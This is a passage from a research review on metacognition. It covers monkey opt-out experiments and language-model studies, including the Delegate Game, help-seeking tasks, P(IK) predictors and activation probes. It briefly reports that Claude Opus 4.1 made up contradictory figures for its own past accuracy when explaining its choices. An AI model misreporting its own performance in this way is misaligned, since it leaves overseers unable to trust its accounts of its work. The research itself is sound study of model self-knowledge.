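A high bet earns more whenever T is greater than 10q. Every trial included a ten-second delay and a one-second view of the picture, so T was always greater than 10. Since q cannot exceed 1, a high bet earned pellets faster even on the red shapes. A monkey that wanted as many pellets as possible should always have bet high, however well it could judge its own memory. Low bets make sense only if monkeys dislike timeouts for some reason beyond the lost time. The monkeys' failure to vary their bets is therefore weak evidence that they could not tell good memories from bad ones.

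### Carruthers's first-order argument

Carruthers set out his first-order account of the animal experiments in 2008 and developed it in later work, including the 2019 paper with Williams. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals have beliefs and desires of varying strength. A monkey may believe strongly or weakly that the picture was a fish.
2. The strength of a belief can affect behaviour without the animal representing it. A weak belief simply has less influence on what the animal does.
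3. An animal can choose between its options by appraising their risks. A monkey with a faint memory expects the test to go badly, so the certain food seems better.
4. When two plans are almost equally strong, a gatekeeping mechanism stops the animal from acting on the one that happens to be ahead, and makes it look for information instead.
5. All these processes involve states about pictures, food and actions. None requires a state about the animal's own mind.
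6. Together, these processes are enough to explain the behaviour in the experiments.

The experiments therefore give no reason to think monkeys have second-order representations. (A later section discusses whether to prefer the first-order account because it posits less.) On this account, a monkey in Hampton's task declines because its memory is weak or missing, but it need not think anything like "I have forgotten".

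Premise 6 is an empirical claim. In *Metacognition is prior*, a commentary from Smith's group, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) object that Carruthers relied on the oldest experiments. They cite the monkey that declined trials according to its own dividing line when feedback was delayed. They also argue that if the opt-out required only first-order abilities, the capuchins and pigeons that failed to use it should have managed it.

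Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk than macaques. In the original task, a capuchin that guessed would be right half the time. In 2016 Beran and colleagues gave capuchins a choice among six items, which cut the success rate of guessing below 20%, and the capuchins began to decline adaptively. Carruthers and Williams take this to confirm the earlier suggestion. The 2024 review adds that the capuchins still declined relatively rarely. The result weakens the argument from capuchins' failure, though it does not show that macaques lack second-order representations.

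Monkeys also use the opt-out less well when they have to do something else at the same time. This might suggest that declining depends on a demanding kind of self-monitoring. Carruthers replies that imagining one's options also takes up working memory, so his account predicts the same interference.

He also predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still opt out sensibly, but would be worse at stating how confident they were. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues tested this in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults. The autistic adults did as well as the others on an opt-out task modelled on the animal experiments, but worse at rating their confidence. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Carruthers and Williams infer that the opt-out task does not draw on metacognition. They concede that the data do not prove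 this, since people could have two separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which supports explicit ratings.

Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated regions of the frontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at judging their past answers but did no worse on the memory tests themselves, so their confidence must have depended on something beyond the process that produced the answers. This is evidence against the view that memory strength alone determines how the monkeys bet, but the deactivation could have damaged a separate estimate of risk rather than an ability to judge their own memory.

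### Whether the gatekeeper is second-order

Couchman and colleagues also challenge premise 5. They argue that the gatekeeper assesses whether the results of first-order thinking can produce a correct response, and that this "meets the definition of a second-order controlled cognitive process". In their view, the process Carruthers describes is metacognitive, although he denies it.

Carruthers and Williams would reply that one process can monitor another without representing it. Their example is the system that directs attention towards whatever seems important. It constantly checks perceptions and memories outside the focus of attention, but it appraises the things they represent, such as a movement at the edge of vision.

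The comparison is imperfect because the attention system responds to what perceptions are about, whereas the gatekeeper responds to the strength of plans, which is a fact about the plans themselves. Still, responding to strength does not automatically amount to representing it. The rope in a tug-of-war stays put when the teams are equal, but it does not represent the teams. The gatekeeper does more than the rope, because it switches the animal to a different kind of behaviour when the plans are close in strength. Some philosophers hold that an internal signal represents whatever it has the job of tracking, and on that view the gatekeeper might well contain a crude second-order representation. On a more demanding view, it would not. Carruthers and Williams allow that second-order representations could be dim and non-conceptual, which makes their position harder to defend because it is then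 less clear what the gatekeeper lacks.

Carruthers once proposed to avoid the confusion by dropping the word "metacognition" and distinguishing executive processes, which control other processes, from metarepresentational ones, which represent mental states. He thinks the monkey experiments give strong evidence of executive processes. The gatekeeper could then be a higher-level controller, as Couchman and colleagues claim, and still represent nothing about the mind, as Carruthers claims.

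### Procedural metacognition

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends a position between the two. She calls a process procedural metacognition if it monitors and controls a cognitive activity without representing it conceptually. In conceptual metacognition, people use beliefs and theories about their own abilities to judge themselves.

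Proust draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat's research into how people judge whether they will remember something. People rely mostly on features of the mental activity other than its content, such as how soon an answer begins to come, how long the search takes, and how many alternatives come up. Unconscious processes turn these cues into a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, and the feeling guides the decision. The person does not need to think about the cues or about memory.

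She suggests that such feelings improve through a form of reinforcement learning that uses internal feedback. The brain keeps a running average of how confident it has been and how things turned out. When current confidence differs from what this record predicts, the mismatch serves as a learning signal. Cues that have accompanied success then come to produce confidence. This resembles Hampton's point that an animal could learn to use a private signal as it would a light on a panel.

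Her evidence comes partly from children. Paulus and colleagues taught children of about three and a half to pair animals with objects, then tested their memory and asked them to rate their confidence on a scale of five smileys. The children's explicit ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. Bernard and colleagues found that three-year-olds could skip hard trials sensibly, and that this ability did not correlate with performance on false-belief tests.

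In these results, as in those of Nicholson and colleagues, sensible behaviour under uncertainty dissociates from explicit judgments about oneself. Proust concludes that there are two kinds of metacognition, while Carruthers concludes that the behavioural kind is not metacognition. Proust objects that defining metacognition as second-order settles a theoretical question by definition. In this report's terms, her procedural metacognition is metacognition in the functional sense, which does not require a second-order representation.

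Experiments could test a remaining difference between the two accounts. On Proust's account, the animal's feelings depend on how its own processing is going, whereas on the risk account they depend on the outcomes it expects. An experimenter could hold the rewards and the chance of success fixed and make a memory come to mind more slowly. If the monkey then declined more often, this would favour Proust's account. The experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues comes close to such a test, but changing a picture's contrast alters its appearance as well as how easily the monkey processes it. Evidence could show which cue monkeys use without settling whether using it counts as metacognition.

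### Consciousness, and where the field stands

The experiment also prompted claims about consciousness. Hampton's paper opens by observing that people are consciously aware of some memories and not of others. A commentary in the same issue of the journal, *Animals know more than we used to think* by the zoologist Donald Griffin, welcomed the experiment as a contribution to the study of animal consciousness. Nicholas Shea and Cecilia Heyes (2010) doubted that representing one's own mental states requires consciousness, so they did not treat metarepresentation alone as enough to show that an animal is conscious. They argued that better evidence would be a memory that the animal could use to guide many different kinds of behaviour. Experimenters could look for this by testing whether success on one task carries over to a range of new ones. On this view, an animal might be conscious of a picture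 it remembers even if it never represents the fact that it remembers.

According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, researchers agreed by 2024 that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but still disagreed about whether this counts as metacognition. The review highlights the psychologist Josef Perner's point that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal is merely in a state or also knows that it is.

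Crystal recommends building explicit computational models of metacognition and looking for procedures in which their predictions differ from those of first-order models. Crystal also recommends models that simulate metacognitive processes across several tasks. Such models could distinguish the metacognitive account from the first-order one only if a second-order representation, as the models define it, changed the animal's behavior.

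## Language models that hand hard questions to a teammate

An experimenter can explain an opt-out task to a language model in a sentence, with none of the months of training that a monkey needs. The model can also describe its own doubts fluently, but its training text is full of people saying how it feels to be unsure, and it can reproduce such descriptions whether or not it has monitored anything. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed the opt-out task from animal research and ignored what models say about themselves. The Delegate Game has three stages:

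1. The model answers every question in a set on its own. This is the baseline test, and it shows which questions the model gets right without help.
2. In a new prompt, the model sees 50 other questions from the same set, with the answers it gave to them but no marks. For each question it also learns whether a teammate got it right. The teammate is imaginary, and Ackerman chooses how accurate its record is.
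3. The model then sees a new question and either answers it or replies with a symbol that hands it to the teammate. Its instructions are to get as many correct answers as possible for the team.

If the model has a chance p of being right and the teammate has a chance t, answering adds p to the team's expected score and delegating adds t. The model should therefore delegate whenever p is below t. With a teammate who is right 40% of the time, it should answer every question it has a better than 40% chance of getting right.

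The teammate also gives the model a reason to set aside what its training text suggests about which questions people find hard, because the record shows how one particular respondent did. Ackerman compared the Delegate Game with a version that had no teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing left the score unchanged. The models' decisions followed their ideas of how hard questions are for people more closely in that version than in the Delegate Game, so the teammate reduced their reliance on those ideas but did not remove it.

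The game used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA, a set of short-answer questions about obscure facts. Because the sets differ in both subject and format, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The models averaged between 30% and 75% correct on the multiple-choice sets and between 9% and 42% on the short-answer ones, so they failed often enough to test whether delegation tracked failure.

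Ackerman tested 17 models, from Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). Ackerman's poster at a 2026 machine-learning conference covers the same 17, so the game's published results do not include GPT-6.

### Removing the surface cues

The team's score reflects several abilities at once. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, compared 11 models and found that eight became more accurate on GPQA by choosing which questions to answer, while only two did on SimpleQA. The models failed on SimpleQA for different reasons. GPT-4o delegated too little, Claude 3 Haiku delegated too much, and DeepSeek's model often changed a right answer to a wrong one between the baseline test and the game. None of these mistakes shows that a model lacked information about its chances of answering correctly.

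Ackerman therefore measured whether the models delegated the questions they had got wrong at baseline, after removing whatever the surface of the question could explain. The tool is a partial correlation. Let x be whether the model was wrong at baseline, y whether it delegated, and z the length of the question. Then

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that length correlates at 0.5 with being wrong and at 0.6 with delegating. If a model used only length to decide when to delegate, being wrong and delegating would correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the partial correlation controlling for length would be zero. If they correlated at 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.29, and the model would be using something other than length to pick out some of its failures.

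Ackerman's analysis controlled for several cues at once. It controlled for the field and a human rating of difficulty on the science questions, and for the topic and type of answer on the factual ones. It also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters, since formulas and dates may make a question look hard. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer the question correctly, offered it seven ranges from under 5% to over 80%, and controlled for the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave to each range.

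This last control may remove too much. A model that finds a question hard may well guess that people would too, so its estimate would carry some of the private signal that the analysis is meant to isolate. The other controls may leave some confounds in place, because no list of surface features is complete. The interim report acknowledges that unknown confounds could lower its figures further.

### What the models did

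Across the 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation with baseline correctness never exceeded 0.3. Many models had a significant correlation on at least one set, but few had one on all four. Newer and more capable models generally did better. Ackerman expected that people would find it easier to tell whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem, but the models did no better on facts. (No people have played the game for comparison.)

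Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong, or unsure and guess correctly. For models that returned token probabilities, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, Ackerman instead used the entropy of the answer options at baseline. In most of these models, entropy correlated significantly with handing off the question on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

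Surface cues predicted the models' decisions about as well, and often better. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better baseline performance, so in those cases the models were delegating the kinds of questions they tended to do better on. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question required a numerical answer, although they had done better than average on such questions.

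The gains for the team were correspondingly small. Only the team with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Part of the problem was that some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The OpenAI models nearly always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all. This lean reflects a model's threshold for delegating and is little evidence of whether it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) proposes using signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the two, to measure how models adjust their decisions to uncertainty and risk, and applies it to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508.

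### Hampton's four classes in a language model

Hampton's four classes of mechanism carry over to language models with some changes. For a language model, the environmental cues are features of the question, such as its topic or an unfamiliar name. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable by giving lower confidence to questions that look difficult, without any self-knowledge. Ackerman's statistical controls address this class directly.

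The game improves on the animal experiments in one respect, because the model gets no reward or penalty after each question and so cannot learn during the game which questions go badly. But the model has already been trained extensively, and its developers may have trained it to be cautious about certain kinds of question. Ackerman replies that models from many developers succeed, and that they do as well on obscure facts, for which developers are unlikely to have prepared them. This makes deliberate training an unlikely explanation of the whole pattern, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that models have learned from ordinary text which topics AI systems tend to get wrong.

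Behavioural cues are the words the model has just written. A model that first wrote "this is a very specific question" could base its decision on that sentence, much as a monkey might use its own hesitation. Ackerman prevented this in the multiple-choice games by telling models to reply with a single symbol. That instruction does not prevent it in models in thinking mode, such as one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they write out their reasoning before replying.

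When Ackerman relaxed the instruction, Claude Opus 4.1 began to explain its decisions. It tracked the teammate's record fairly well but made up its own, claiming in one reply to have got 22% of the earlier questions right and in another 64%. Some of its decisions also contradicted the reasoning that came before them. The game was designed not to rely on self-reports like these.

The third class is response competition. The standard game is prone to it because the letters A to D and the symbol for delegating compete as tokens at the same position in the text. A language model gives each possible token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The table shows three invented questions in which the delegating token always scores 4.

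| Question | Scores for A, B, C, D | Probability of the best answer at baseline | Entropy at baseline | Highest-scoring token in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.17 bits | A |
| Middling | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 0.81 | 0.97 bits | A |
| Hard | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.37 | 1.84 bits | Delegate |

The model in the table delegates the question with the highest entropy, even though its tendency to delegate is the same for every question. This is the constant-tendency model from the animal literature, applied to choices between tokens instead of paddles.

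To test for competition between tokens, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first produced only a token for "answer" or "delegate", and saw the question again if it chose to answer. Several models that had succeeded in the standard game still made choices that correlated with entropy, but less strongly. The drop could mean that token competition had contributed to the original result, or, as Ackerman suggests, that the awkward procedure confused the models.

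This control resembles Hampton's choice before the test, but it is weaker. The language model has already read the question and all four options, and its layers can favour one of them before it produces the decision token. The variant therefore excludes competition between output tokens, but the decision could still depend on how strongly the model already favours an answer.

The last class, introspection, also has no control of its own. Ackerman uses the word for the correlation that remains once the other three classes are removed. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, the first report on the game, goes further and calls success in it a test of metacognition "and thus of self-awareness".

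### What the strength of a belief predicts

A first-order account also predicts the residual correlation. Suppose 100 multiple-choice questions are identical on every control, so surface cues can't help. The model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.4 on the other 50. These probabilities are accurate, so it would get 45 of the first group right and 20 of the second. The teammate is right 60% of the time. The model follows a rule about the world, which is to give an answer if it is more than 60% likely to be true and otherwise hand the question over.

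This model delegates exactly the 50 questions on which its belief is weak. Its delegation correlates perfectly with its entropy, because entropy takes one value for all the strong beliefs and another for all the weak ones. Delegation correlates with being wrong at only about 0.52, because some strong beliefs are false and some weak ones are true.

Real models are less consistent. In the Delegate Game, models' answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time. If the imaginary model follows its rule on three quarters of the questions and does the opposite on the rest, the correlation with entropy falls to 0.5 and the correlation with being wrong to about 0.26, both close to the largest values Ackerman found. The team would get about 69 questions right, compared with 65 for the model alone and 60 for the teammate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a gain of roughly this size.

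A model that followed the second-order rule "hand over any question on which my confidence is below 60%" would produce the same numbers, so the residual correlation does not support one account over the other.

The result is still informative. If the controls are adequate, the models delegate using a signal that an observer could not reconstruct from the topic, length and difficulty ratings. The models then have privileged access relative to that observer, which puts them in the same position as a monkey that declines a test when its memory of a picture is faint.

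### Changing the signal directly

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for a private signal in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form and measured confidence from the token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

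GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as any of the other predictors. One of these was how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, which gives the imagined observer a record of the model's own attempts. Another was a summary of each question's wording and topic. The summary kept only 23% of the variation in the full description, so an observer with more of that information might have predicted the abstentions better.

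Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model. They averaged its activations over questions where its best answer was well ahead of the abstain option, subtracted the average for questions where the two were close, and added the difference to its activations while it worked on 500 new questions. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest intervention towards high confidence lowered this to 7.0%, and the strongest towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

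Adding the pattern made answers more probable and abstaining less so, which shows that the pattern has a causal role. But this is limited evidence about mechanism, because the researchers built the pattern to capture the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, and that gap decides the outcome under response competition. A model that did not assess its own uncertainty would respond in the same way if an experimenter strengthened its leaning towards an answer.

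Kumaran and colleagues argue separately for a second-order reading, based on the ratings that models give to answers they have already produced. The section on such ratings covers this argument. They describe their results as consistent with that reading but not proof of it.

### Models that ask for help at a loss

The rule in the example above compares the strength of a belief with the teammate's accuracy. Nearly all of Ackerman's models did delegate more to a better teammate. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this comparison more severely, and it mostly failed.

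The main experiment used seven open-weight models. Five were Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the others were Gemma-4-E4B and SmolLM3-3B. Each model saw four answer options and a fifth option to consult an expert, along with the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, without mentioning the expert.

All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. The terms of the offer had much less effect. When asking carried no penalty and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, a model that maximised its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a 4.3-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. At the highest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a model that answered wrongly itself scored 0. The models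 still asked on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

Response competition would produce choices like these, which follow confidence and barely respond to the payoffs. The design allows that explanation, because asking and answering were again competing tokens at the same position. The results don't show that the models lacked a signal of confidence, however. In a separate task with no knowledge questions, they identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but chose the better action from the stated accuracies and costs only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. They may have had the information about themselves but failed at the arithmetic needed to use it.

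In another experiment, by You and colleagues, eight small models could consult a larger one. Replacing the models' own decisions with an external rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. A version of the rule that used only each model's average accuracy, and not its confidence on particular questions, did just as well. A well-chosen policy can therefore improve a team's results using only a track record, which is a public cue like the one Hampton's psychologist has about the six-year-old's question.

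Their wider comparison of 46 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, is the nearest thing to a test on current systems. When the expert was right 80% of the time and the cost was highest, 28 models clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. Small differences between models mean little, because the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 questions per model and had to vary the response format. The comparison also lacks Ackerman's controls for surface cues and cannot show whether newer models have better access to their own uncertainty.

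### Agents trained by reward

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the animal experiments. They tested deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Both kinds of system had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They were rewarded for a correct choice and punished for a wrong one, and they could also make no choice. The researchers measured how often each system made no choice as the stimuli became more alike, and found limited evidence that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

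An associative explanation is hard to avoid for the reinforcement-learning agents. They learn which action brings the most reward in each situation, so stored reward values like the imaginary dolphin's could produce the pattern.

The same difficulty applies to the vision-language models for a different reason. The similarity of two stimuli is a public cue, so a system that declines more often as they become more alike may be responding only to what is in the images. Hampton's remedy for the dolphin, moving the task to a new range of stimuli after training, would also work here, with less effort. An experimenter could also separate difficulty from similarity by testing whether, among equally similar pairs, a system declines the ones that it, in particular, gets wrong.

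## Language models that say in advance whether they know an answer

A model indicates its uncertainty indirectly when it hands a question to a teammate, but researchers can also ask it, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters to make this judgment.

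They added a small output unit to each model. The unit takes the activations at the last token of a question and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To get training data, they had the model answer each question 30 times, choosing tokens with some randomness. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal output was about 0.67. They then trained the whole model and the new unit to match these labels.

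A common score for such predictions is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer has a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen question it cannot. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
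| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia could, to some extent, rank other kinds of question by how likely it was to know the answer, though the probabilities it gave were often too low on unfamiliar tasks. The probabilities also depended on the rest of the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer, or P(IK). When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the model had never trained on questions with articles attached.

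### What the question gives away

Kadavath and colleagues point out in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and not whether it knows the answer. This is the first-order explanation, and a question contains a lot of evidence about its difficulty. One about someone's birth year shows its topic, how obscure the person is, and that the answer must be a year. Pretraining text mentions famous people more often than obscure ones, so the model can learn from it how likely anyone is to know a given person's birth year. From the labels, the model then learns which kinds of question it tends to fail. An outsider with the same record of its successes and failures could learn this too. Even the rodeo result fits this explanation, since an outsider who could read the article would also raise their estimate.

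Cues like these can produce high scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about famous people and 50 of 100 about obscure people. A predictor assigns a 0.95 probability of a correct answer to every question about a famous person and 0.5 to every question about an obscure one. Of the 145 questions the model gets right, 95 are about famous people, and of the 55 it gets wrong, 50 are about obscure people. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is about 0.78, although the predictor cannot distinguish the obscure questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

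Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such cues in standard tests. By guessing, a model will get at least half of yes/no questions right but almost no open ones, so the form of a question predicts success. The topic also predicts success if a model is strong in science and weak in history. Faulty marking creates another cue. When a test accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are marked wrong, and a predictor learns to expect failure on similar questions.

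To correct for this, they estimate how well information about the question alone would predict success, and subtract that from the predictor's total score. By this measure, existing methods rely heavily on the question. The subtraction is probably too strict, though. Models tend to have weaker memories of obscure subjects, so information about the question overlaps with information about the model's memory, and the subtraction counts the overlap as information about the question.

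Seo and colleagues also object to tests that use questions nobody can answer. One well-known set, SelfAware, includes "Do you like to go to the mountains?" A model that declines this question has recognised what sort of question it is, and declining would be the right response however much the model knew about mountains.

The objection applies to a prominent negative result. Steyvers and Peters, who find the literature divided, cite Griot and colleagues (2025) for the view that language models lack essential metacognition. Griot and colleagues used medical questions whose answers were missing or unknown. Noticing that the right diagnosis is missing from a list takes medical knowledge, and a model could do it without assessing its own mind. A model can also fail such a test because it avoids the option saying that the answer is missing, regardless of how well it can judge its own knowledge.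 When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model was biased against choosing it.

### Predictors built on other models

A more direct test is to compare a model's predictions about what it knows with another model's. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining text. In the trivia test set, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and another 826 only by B. A's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 0.463 on the questions only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those only B did. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did.

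Each model therefore favoured its own questions by about 6 points. But each had trained on its own record, and could have learned which topics it did well on. To test this, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. Predictors of A's success reached an AUROC of 0.863 whether they started from A or from B. Predictors of B's success did better when they started from B, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846 from A.

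*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have an advantage in predicting their own success. The models were trained to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Neither had an advantage. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen's accuracy on the task was 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that prediction depends on having seen a model's record rather than on introspection.

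The comparison is weaker than it looks. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success for Llama would work about as well as either model's predictions. The equal scores may mean only that neither model used much information from the questions to make its predictions.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal inside six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had received no such training. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each question, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then scored new questions by how far their activations lay along this difference. As the outsider, they used a classifier that received a numerical summary of the question from a separate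 OpenAI embedding model.

On new trivia questions, the outside predictor had a higher AUROC than the activation-based predictor for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.852 and 0.804. But when the researchers applied both predictors, without retraining, to questions about which country a city is in, the activation-based predictor scored higher for all six models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.880, against 0.672 for the outside predictor. The activation-based predictor also predicted success better than the models' own stated estimates of how likely they were to answer correctly. On factual questions, the AUROC of those estimates ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.76.

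Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the transfer to new topics as evidence that the model has a signal about its own competence that is not in the question's wording. But a large language model may simply encode public cues, such as a person's fame, better than the embedding model did. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which anyone would expect it to know. Separating these explanations would require an outside predictor with knowledge as broad as the model's.

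In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across whole test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers suspected that there was an advantage but that agreement between models was hiding it. On factual questions, two models are both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

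They therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

The advantage is small. After the researchers added a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, the AUROC gaps on trivia ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over the layers they probed. Gemma had the largest gap. Judging from the published figures, its own activations scored about 0.53 and the best outside predictor scored about 0.50, which is chance. At the best layers, Gemma's gap was 0.081, but its own activations still scored only about 0.56.

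The test is also biased against the outside model. On these questions, the outside model fails wherever the target succeeds, so any information in its activations about whether it can recall the answer itself would favor the wrong prediction about the target. The gap may therefore overstate how much a model's own activations add. But this bias could arise only if activations do carry information about whether their own model can recall the answer, so it does not explain the result away.

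### Two equally obscure questions

A private signal would have to explain cases like the following. Suppose a model is asked for the birth years of two minor painters, each mentioned on 40 pages of its training text. The two questions have the same topic, the same form of answer and equally obscure subjects, but by some accident of training the model has learned only the first date. Over 30 attempts at each question, it gets the first right 27 times and the second 3 times, so the ideal values of P(IK) are 0.9 and 0.1.

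An outsider who knows that the model answers about half of such questions correctly gives both painters 0.5. Over many pairs like this one, half of the answers will be right, so the outsider is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which painter's date the model knows. Suppose the model gives 0.8 for the first painter and 0.3 for the second. This difference of 0.5 cannot come from cues in the questions, because the cues are identical. If the model instead gave 0.95 for Darwin and 0.5 for both painters, the difference would be almost as large, but the outsider could have given the same numbers.

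Real questions are hard to match this closely. One approach is to count how often each name appears in the training text, which is possible when that text is public, as it was for the models in which Šekrst searched for denials of consciousness. Such a control seems to matter, because when Ashuach and colleagues stripped factual questions down to their nouns and names, these alone accounted for a substantial part of the predictive power. Much of that power, then, comes from familiarity with the subject. This familiarity is internal to the model, but someone with a count of the names could probably estimate it quite well.

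Invented facts allow a closer match between the questions a model can answer and those it can't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes teaching a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events. The set came out in June 2025, after the model was released. The model's accuracy on the whole set rose from 1.5% to 51.6%. No real-world text could indicate which half it knew.

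They measured its self-knowledge by asking in a separate prompt whether it knew each answer, and computing

d′ = z(share of "yes" when it is right) − z(share of "yes" when it is wrong)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If the two shares are equal, d′ is zero. After the lessons it was 0.20, which is what a model would score if it replied "yes" to 54% of the questions it got right and 46% of those it got wrong. The model had learned the facts but could barely indicate which ones.

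The researchers then trained the model to judge its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and had each copy answer questions and separately state whether it knew the answers. A right answer with a "yes" earned two points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned none, and any answer with a "no" earned one. They moved the model towards the copies that scored best, and repeated this. The model's d′ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65, equivalent to about 63% against 37%, while its accuracy stayed at 51%.

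This result is hard to explain by general difficulty, because the training never covered judgments about the fictional events. But it comes from one small model, and the lessons used the questions themselves, so the model might have been responding to having seen a question before. An outsider could do the same with a list of the lessons, though not with the questions alone.

The same study shows why simple agreement between a model's claims and its results is a poor measure. Gemini 3 Flash, released in late 2025, answered 92.7% of trivia questions correctly and claimed to know 96.3% of the answers. Its claims matched its results 90.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three commercial models tested. A model that always claimed to know the answer would have matched 92.7% of the time. Gemini's d′ was 0.68, lower than GPT 5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95. But these figures come from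 trivia, where how famous a subject is also helps predict whether a model knows the answer.

### Whether memory strength is enough

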